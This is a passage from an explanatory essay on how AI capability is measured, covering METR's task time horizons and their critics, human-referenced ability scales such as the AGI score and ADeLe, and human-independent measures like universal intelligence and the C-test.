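Suppose an agent solves 77% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of those that take four hours. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon lies halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That is one hour, which is two doublings from 15 minutes and two from four hours. With logarithms to base 2, *β* is about 0.6. The curve then reaches 80% at about 12 minutes, which is this agent's 80% horizon.

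The factor of five between the two horizons is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### From two seconds to a working week

The first set had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. A typical one-hour task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples of the result. The longest, which included the RE-Bench research tasks, took a working day or more.

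The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, almost 12 doublings in about six years. The trend fitted to all the leading models was slightly slower, with one doubling about every seven months, and o3 lay above it. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

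Critics soon objected that the estimates depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the human times for the rest.

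The table shows the revised estimates for four models. It also includes the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after joining METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
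| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Measured time horizons depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When the original task set was revised, the horizon of the same GPT-4 fell by more than half from 8.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55% from 2.3 hours. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. According to METR, this is because the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

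The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks. The same ceiling effect hides differences between perfect Olympiad scores. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model's ability.

METR therefore added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes press reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a week" is mainly how long experts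 think such tasks would take.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon but changes the trend little. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. An error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

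One of those versions accounted for people's failed attempts, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left the failures out of the human times. A task that most people fail can therefore look short if the few who solve it are quick. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

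### What human time does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works. The formula does not include the AI's running time, which separated systems with equal scores in the Olympiad. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go.

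The time horizon also leaves out cost. If one model solves a task for $1 and another for $500, the task adds equally to both horizons. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks whether the limit was high enough, so the result holds for a particular budget, although the horizon does not show what that budget was.

METR now runs each agent six times per task and uses its average success rate, so the horizon describes a single instance. METR also does not count work that could easily be divided among copies as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

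A 50% success rate can also combine very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies with a perfect checker could turn the mixed results into successes, but the success rate would rise only to about two thirds if the model has no chance on the tasks it always failed.

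Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

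### Two minutes at a screen, weeks in a library

Human time works as a unit for measuring AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This was usually true of METR's original tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. But those tasks ranged from one second to many hours, and over such a wide range even a rough measure of difficulty explains much of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that human time may explain little among tasks of a few minutes.

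The time a task takes humans is not a reliable guide to AI performance when tasks use different channels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tests from other fields and found that horizons grew exponentially there too. In METR's preliminary figures, software, science questions, mathematics contests and video had roughly similar horizons, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter.

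Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI* describes one of these computer tests, OSWorld. People completed about 73% of its simple tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Recognizing a button and moving the mouse to it adds little to the human time, but these steps can be the hardest part of the task for a model that reads screens poorly. The 2025 figures are out of date for current models, which have since finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen image alone. METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

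People's slow reading distorts the scale in the other direction. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. At 238 words a minute, a person could need 700 hours to find one fact in ten million words. If METR counted this as a 700-hour task, a model with a good search tool would get a very long time horizon while doing very little reasoning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions the same two exceptions, simple spatial problems that are hard for AI and very long jobs that it does quickly, but describes human time as a useful "common currency" because the trend is so clear.

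METR replies that such a search is not a long task, since many people could divide the text among themselves. That excludes the extreme cases, but slow reading and typing also take up part of many tasks that can't be divided. For example, two tasks that each take a person an hour have the same length on METR's scale. In one, a programmer spends ten minutes deciding what to write and 50 minutes typing 6,000 words at 120 words a minute. In the other, the programmer spends the whole hour looking for a fault and then changes one line. A model that writes 47 words a second, like Claude Fable 5.1, could produce the 6,000 words in about two minutes, but its speed would help much less with finding the fault.

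A tester could correct for this by recording how long people spend reading, typing and thinking, and checking which of these predicts the models' failures. A cruder fix is to report a separate time horizon for each kind of work. A single average over screen tasks and text searches would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included, much as a combined score for text and pictures does.

### Newcomers and maintainers

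The same task can also take two people very different amounts of time. METR compared how long contractors and the staff who maintain its software took to solve a small set of real problems in that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They were skilled programmers too, but the maintainers already knew how the software worked and where to look.

A problem that takes a contractor five hours would therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An AI system that solves it could be said to have a five-hour or a half-hour ability, depending on whom METR timed. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

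This makes sense given what a model remembers. Its weights may hold more general knowledge of programming than any contractor has, but they don't normally hold last month's discussion of why a colleague removed a certain function. A new instance has to work out such things from the files, as a contractor does. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

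METR makes its tasks self-contained so that neither the people nor the AI need knowledge from elsewhere. This is fair to both sides, but it leaves out the advantage that such knowledge gives experienced employees in most real jobs. If newcomers also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on longer work, a newcomer's 40-hour week would correspond to between two and eight hours of a maintainer's time. But METR measured this ratio on only a few short problems, so it may not hold for week-long projects, during which the newcomer also learns.

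An operator may be able to overcome this disadvantage by keeping notes on a project, as the Pokémon harnesses did, or by copying the memory state of an instance that has already studied the code. METR's tasks don't measure how well this works because they are self-contained. A test could give people and models a series of tasks in the same code and measure how much faster or more reliable each becomes.

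Kwa and colleagues chose one month for their forecast partly because new employees often become productive after about a month. A model that can complete month-long tasks might therefore also be able to learn a project as a new colleague does.

### Work that software cannot mark

Another objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. In most of them, the instructions are clear, nothing changes while the agent is working, and software can check the result. AI companies can train their models most easily on this kind of task, because automatic checking lets a model make huge numbers of practice attempts. Such tasks therefore favour AI over people, whose training at work rarely depends on automatic checking.

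Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. It argues that METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself considers such tasks closer to real work.

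METR found that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This gives some support to the measured growth rate but not to the task lengths, so an employer cannot rely on those lengths to tell whether a model can do a particular two-hour job. Software could also score every task in both halves. In later work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

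The November 2026 update includes some tasks that require human judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a horizon from them, and it isn't obvious what human time to assign to a good idea, which may come in a minute or not at all.

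Tests on real office work have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's own tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

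Naam took those longer horizons from extrapolations based on a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and counting them as failures would shorten the internal horizons. Familiarity may matter even more. If the companies' human times are for employees who know their projects well, METR's ratio of between 5 and 18 would by itself reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold.

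## Scales built on human abilities

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty only by the time people need to complete it. Two other proposals describe an AI system by a profile of separate abilities, and also define their units by human performance. One scores a system out of 100 on how well it matches a well-educated adult in ten areas. The other uses the share of the world's population that could answer the same questions.

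### Ten areas at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive skills. To turn this definition into a score, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most current intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by finding which scores rise and fall together in a century of test results. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at folding them too, so the theory treats both skills as signs of one broad ability, visual processing.

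One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body, though they kept sight and hearing. They arranged the rest into ten areas worth 10% each:

| Area | What the tests require | GPT-4 (2023), % | GPT-5 (2025), % |
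|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new information days later | 0 | 0 |
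| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models, so the table shows how the scale works but not how capable AI is now.

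Each area consists of small tests with thresholds. To test induction, or finding the rule behind a set of examples, the researchers use pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices. A result below the human median earns no points, one between the median and the 90th percentile earns 1, and a higher one earns 2. The system takes the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, with equal weight for each version. GPT-5 received 2 of the 4 points. It may have earned 2 points in words and none with pictures, or 1 point in each, but readers can't tell which from the published score.

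At least 30 of the 100 points require images or sound, so a system that handles only text cannot score above 70%. A blind adult would lose at least 16 points. Few sighted adults would get full marks either, because one task is to produce a short video of, for example, a bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to express complicated images, but they consider turning ideas into images an essential part of intelligence today. The researchers therefore chose the standard for a score of 100% themselves rather than measuring it in people.

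### Remembering in a new session

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. In a typical test, the system reads a 3,000-word story, learns a phone number or sees several faces with their names. It must then recall what it learned after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester asks the questions in a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off.

Many of these tests would be easy without the new session, because a model with a large context window could reread the story without having stored anything. People have no equivalent of a new session, since they keep their memories from one day to the next.

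Hendrycks and colleagues call it *capability contortion* when a system uses strengths in one area to make up for a weakness in another. A large context window can make up for missing long-term storage, and web search can make up for unreliable recall. They argue that such workarounds make a system look more general than it is. Long contexts take a lot of computation and cannot hold the experience that accumulates over weeks of work. Search retrieves facts from a database, but it doesn't give a system a memory of its own past. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

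This resembles the dispute over notes in Pokémon, and the answer again depends on whether the aim is to compare abilities or to predict results in use. Managing the context well was enough for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but it may not be enough for a job that requires remembering what a colleague said months earlier.

The test rules also leave some cases open. A chat service might save notes about a user and load them into every new session. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as an example of a forbidden tool, but a tester would have to decide whether the notes are a tool or part of the system, and that decision could change the score by up to ten points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The theory fixes the broad abilities in advance, so supporters of the definition can't as easily adjust them to suit a verdict. But whoever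 applies the definition still has to choose the weights, the memory conditions, how to treat modality and how to combine the scores.

### How much one weakness should count

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every area equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tasks, but the researchers note that this need not be true of machines. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its task areas from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. On that scale, a system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to move would get 50%.

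Averaging causes a separate problem. Suppose a test has two areas, and one system scores 50% in both while another scores 100% in one and zero in the other. Both average 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives the balanced system 50% and the lopsided one zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the ten areas with a formula that covers both methods:

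score = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the scores in the ten areas, each as a percentage of full marks, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and negative values give low scores even more weight. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point higher than the figure in the table above.

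GPT-5's overall score of 24% depends heavily on how the formula treats a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero whatever its other scores were, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny number. The published results fit a replacement of one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, the overall score would be about 36%, which is one and a half times as high. No memory test could distinguish between these two replacements, so the choice between them has no basis in the evidence.

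Fourati bases the argument for strictness on people, whose abilities support one another and who usually struggle if one is extremely weak. AI systems seem less constrained, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without any long-term memory storage. How much a weakness matters also depends on the work. A translator of contracts needs no sense of rhythm, but an assistant that forgets every conversation would be hard to work with over several months.

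Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. In their example, a system that scores 90% but has no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The profile is more useful than the total because readers can apply their own weights to it, as they can with separate scores for text and pictures.

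### Levels that show how rare an ability is

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose levels that show how many people could match a system's performance, which a score such as 57% doesn't show. They argue that "human level" usually refers to people who were easy to recruit, such as students or online workers, and they want to compare systems with the world population instead.

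These scales start from ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Using written definitions, a language model rates how much each test question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the ADeLe collection contains 16,108 rated questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

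For spatial and physical reasoning, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* places copying text without regard to its layout at level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind at level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device at level 5. For most kinds of knowledge, its levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

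A model's ability is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, provided that the questions demand no more of any other ability. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half the level-4 logic questions that don't also require advanced chemistry. Zhou and colleagues point out that this score does not depend on which other models have been tested. Microsoft's *ADeLe* adds that testers can use the ratings to predict how a model will do on new tasks.

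The definitions alone don't make the scales comparable, because a level-3 logic question may be much harder for people than a level-3 history question. Romero and colleagues therefore define a level by the share of people who would succeed:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and *B* is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. If *B* is 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. At level 5, one person in 100,000 would succeed.

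### From five samples to the whole world

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used results from five sources:

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public-domain ability test | Mostly students and young adults, many in the United States | 25 |
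| UK Biobank | Middle-aged and older adults in the UK | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

They asked language models to estimate the worldwide success rate from these samples. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The prompt gave a model the question, the pupils' success rate and a description of the pupils, and asked how likely a random person in the world was to answer correctly. The model had to allow for people who never went to school, have forgotten their mathematics or have dementia. The world's population also includes babies, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would.

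The researchers checked the method on success rates they could verify. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as the women who took a test, and had it predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the best model, GPT-5 Chat, was wrong by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

On TIMSS it apparently did not. The best model was wrong by 12.1 points, compared with 12.9 for the simple assumption. The model's predictions also ranked the questions less accurately, and their correlation with the true rates was 0.71 instead of 0.83. Results varied greatly by country. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, predictions and true rates correlated at about 0.59. In another group, with countries as different as Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02.

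Romero and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. That may be so, but a method for estimating how the world would do has to work above all for people outside the English-speaking countries where it worked best, since they are most of the world's population.

The check is also easier than the real task, because the group is part of the sample whose rate the model predicts. For the world as a whole there is no correct answer, and the models disagree widely. On 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek V3.1's worldwide estimates differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the other four models' by at least 34 points on average, although they all describe the same people.

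At the higher levels, even a small error in estimating the share of people who can answer a question seriously affects its level. A question that 1% can answer is at level 2 and one that 4% can answer is at level 1.4, whereas the difference between 50% and 53% hardly affects the level. At level 5, where one person in 100,000 succeeds, a sample of 189 people would almost certainly include nobody who could answer.

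*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* judges the worldwide estimates too fragile to use for now, although Romero shared the human data with its authors. Instead, it uses real pupils' results on 183 TIMSS questions to define a hypothetical good pupil aged 13 or 14, who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, leading models overtook this pupil in all seven groups of abilities that could be compared. This claim is more modest than one about humanity, but the evidence for it is much better.

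### What the conversion found

Romero and colleagues then checked whether *B* was 10 for every ability. For each ability, they selected the questions that required at least as much of it as of any other ability, and fitted a straight line to the average estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level. The slope gives *B*. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula and a world population of 8.3 billion.

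| What the question demands | *B* | People who would succeed at level 5 | Level at which one living person would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33 million | 6.6 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 1 in 1.5 million | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption* | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,400 | 14 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 16 | 41 |
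| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 10 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 | 99 |

If these figures are even roughly right, a profile on the original ADeLe scales is misleading. A model at level 5 in both attention and comprehension would look balanced, although by human standards its attention would be extraordinary and its comprehension only good.

Some of the figures cannot be right as they stand, such as the one implying that a third of all people, including infants, could write assembly instructions for a complex machine. One reason is that *B* gives only the steepness of each line, and the lines start at different heights. The line for spatial reasoning starts at 1.95 and the one for volume at −0.55, so making the scales comparable requires shifting them as well as stretching them.

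The choice of questions is probably another reason. Romero and colleagues excluded every question that needed a picture, so their spatial scale uses only problems described in words. People usually see the objects they reason about, and the grid puzzles discussed earlier show how much the format can change what a problem demands. The data are also limited, with at most five averages behind each line. The line for social reasoning slopes the wrong way, implying that more demanding questions are easier for people. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

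Romero and colleagues also report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities. This is plausible because language models are trained on so much text. It also fits part of the table, where far fewer people reach level 5 in knowledge than in quantitative reasoning or comprehension. But even fewer reach it in volume or attention, so the finding must also depend on the levels that the models reached. The paper does not give these levels on the converted scales, so the size of the lead is unknown.

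### Above the best human

With *B* at 10, the highest finite level on the world-population scale is just below 10, where only one living person would succeed. If nobody can solve a problem, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level. The scale therefore cannot show that one unsolved problem is harder than another, which a comparison of the most advanced systems might need.

In practice the problem starts much lower on the scale, because no question in the ADeLe collection is rated above 5. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that scores for the strongest models therefore depend on how reliably they answer questions far below their limits. The AGI score has a ceiling in every test. For example, GPT-4 had already earned the one point available for writing speed, so a faster model can't score any higher for speed.

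Neither proposal has an obvious way to account for copying. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if present trends in computing lasted another decade, operators could replace each instance they run today with more instances than there are people. Each instance would get the same AGI score as if it were the only one. A tester could let a thousand instances take the tests together, but the human standard is one adult working alone, so the result would compare a group with an individual.

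Senses that people lack cause a different problem. Human tests contain no questions about them, so an AI system gets no credit for reading radar signals directly. Adding such questions to the world-population scale would not help much, because the share of people who succeed is low whether the problem is hard or the input is unfamiliar. Almost nobody could answer a simple question from raw radar data, so the formula would put it at a very high level, as if it required exceptional reasoning.

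Romero and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for keeping people as the reference. Policymakers and the public have a sense of what people can do, and they need comparisons with people to judge which jobs AI might take over and what risks it poses. The researchers also do not consider the method circular. A community could define a unit of length by the average human foot and then use it to measure anything, including feet. Similarly, once human data have fixed the scales, testers can place any group of people or any AI system on them. The researchers suggest, for example, that the pupils in PISA might be above the world average in monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge.

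They also mention horsepower, a unit that began with horses and can now describe a mill or a light bulb. An engine of 200 horsepower does the work of 200 horses, but abilities do not add up the way power does. A hundred people who can each solve level-2 problems cannot necessarily solve a level-4 problem together. Extending their scale beyond the most capable person therefore requires a rule that doesn't involve counting people. ADeLe's written definitions could provide one, but someone would first have to define level 6 and find questions that belong there.

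## Scales that do not depend on humans

A scale that does not depend on humans needs tasks that any system can attempt and a way to calculate their difficulty. Even people are sometimes unable to attempt a task they could solve. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and those around her believed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised that she could spell out words by blinking. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses such cases to argue that testers should keep the task the same and adapt the interface to each test-taker.

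### One task, many interfaces

The same arithmetic problem might reach one test-taker as speech, another as text and a third as flashes of light, and the answers might come back as words, key presses or blinks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call an interface fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. An assistant who recites the alphabet and notes the letter at which a patient blinks changes only how the answer is conveyed. If the assistant also guesses the rest of each word, part of the answer may be the assistant's. The chessboard picture discussed earlier has the opposite fault, because it hides whether castling is still allowed.

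As the chess notation showed, two versions of a task can contain the same information but require different amounts of work. An encrypted exam paper contains every question, but no candidate could answer it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want further limits on how much computation the translation may require. Even an easy translation can affect scores. They show one puzzle both as a string of characters and as a coloured picture, and expect people to score much higher with the picture.

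The tester also has to choose a speed and a resolution. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could note the positions of nine numerals after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. If quick perception is not the ability under test, people need a longer look. The proposed score is therefore the best that a system can reach at any setting:

score = max<sub>*θ*</sub> (score at setting *θ*, given unlimited testing time).

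Here *θ* is one combination of speed and resolution. If a system scores 20% when each question is visible for one second, 70% at ten seconds and 65% at a minute, its overall score is 70%, the highest of the three.

Nobody can be sure of having found the maximum, because there are infinitely many settings and an untried one may be better. In animal research, finding the right setting can take decades. The measured maximum is therefore usually an underestimate, as it was for Allatt before anyone noticed the blinking.

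A long search for the best setting can also inflate the score. The test-taker may learn the task during the search, although a tester can prevent this with an AI system by resetting it before each trial. Luck can also raise the score, for example when a tester picks a model's best format after seeing the results. The chosen setting therefore needs a fresh test.

### People and a simple program get the same score

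In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried this approach on 20 people from a university department and on a program that used Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation.

The player moved between cells, three in the first exercise and nine in the last. Two other figures, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern of moves and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. Players had to work out which figure was which and where each would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would average zero. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, while the program received the contents of the cells as data. Each side made 350 moves over seven exercises.

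The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was too small to show that the two were equal, but the reported statistics are consistent with a human lead of at most about 0.05. Scores in both groups fell as the pattern became more complex, so the test measured something in each group, though it did not distinguish between them.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the test, because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They had tuned the program on similar exercises, trying 400 combinations of settings, and it started each exercise afresh, while people carried over what they had learned from the last one. The figures also did not react to the player, so social skill was useless. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers rejected the test because its result contradicted what they already believed about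 people. People therefore remained the standard for judging the test, even though no human scores were used to design it.

### Every possible task, weighted by simplicity

Any particular set of tasks may suit one kind of system. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a set in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a measure for machines that may be very different from humans. The measure includes every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives simpler ones more weight:

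intelligence of *π* = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the system, *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the system's expected reward in that environment. *K* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a *K* of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a *K* of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

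No computer can calculate this sum. It covers infinitely many environments and requires *K*, which no general method can find. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running. Some of these will never stop, and no procedure can always tell which.

The measure also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language in which the programs are written. Suppose machine A can describe noughts and crosses in 20 bits and a maze in 30, while machine B needs 30 and 20. On A, noughts and crosses has 1,024 times the weight of the maze, and on B the ratio is reversed. If one system plays noughts and crosses perfectly but gets lost in the maze, and another does the opposite, which one ranks higher can depend on the machine.

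A theorem shows that any two machines' values of *K* differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the measure gives most of the weight to the shortest ones. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) adds that the measure ignores speed and that most of the environments would not distinguish between systems, because every system would soon get stuck. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected a similar weighting in their own test, where simple patterns dominated and left little room for rich interaction.

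### Difficulty in bits

A more practical approach is to use one kind of task and calculate how hard each example is. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado did this with letter series in the *C-test*. The series "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a difficulty of 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" alternates between two rules, continues with g, and has a difficulty of 12. These difficulties are calculated from the programs that generate the series, not from how many people solve them. People nevertheless did worse on the series with higher difficulties, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores.

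In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe weakened the case for using IQ tests to measure general intelligence in machines. They wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the average person's score, though nobody would call it intelligent.

The difficulty measure is a version of *Levin complexity*, which adds running time to the length of a program:

*Kt* = the smallest value of (length in bits + log<sub>2</sub> of the number of steps).

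Suppose a 10-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program prints it in 8. Adding each program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its step count gives 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 + 3 = 18, so *Kt* is 18 unless another program has a lower total. Unlike *K*, *Kt* is computable. Once a program with a total of 18 is known, any better one must be shorter than 18 bits and finish in fewer than 2<sup>18</sup> steps, so a computer can check all the candidates.

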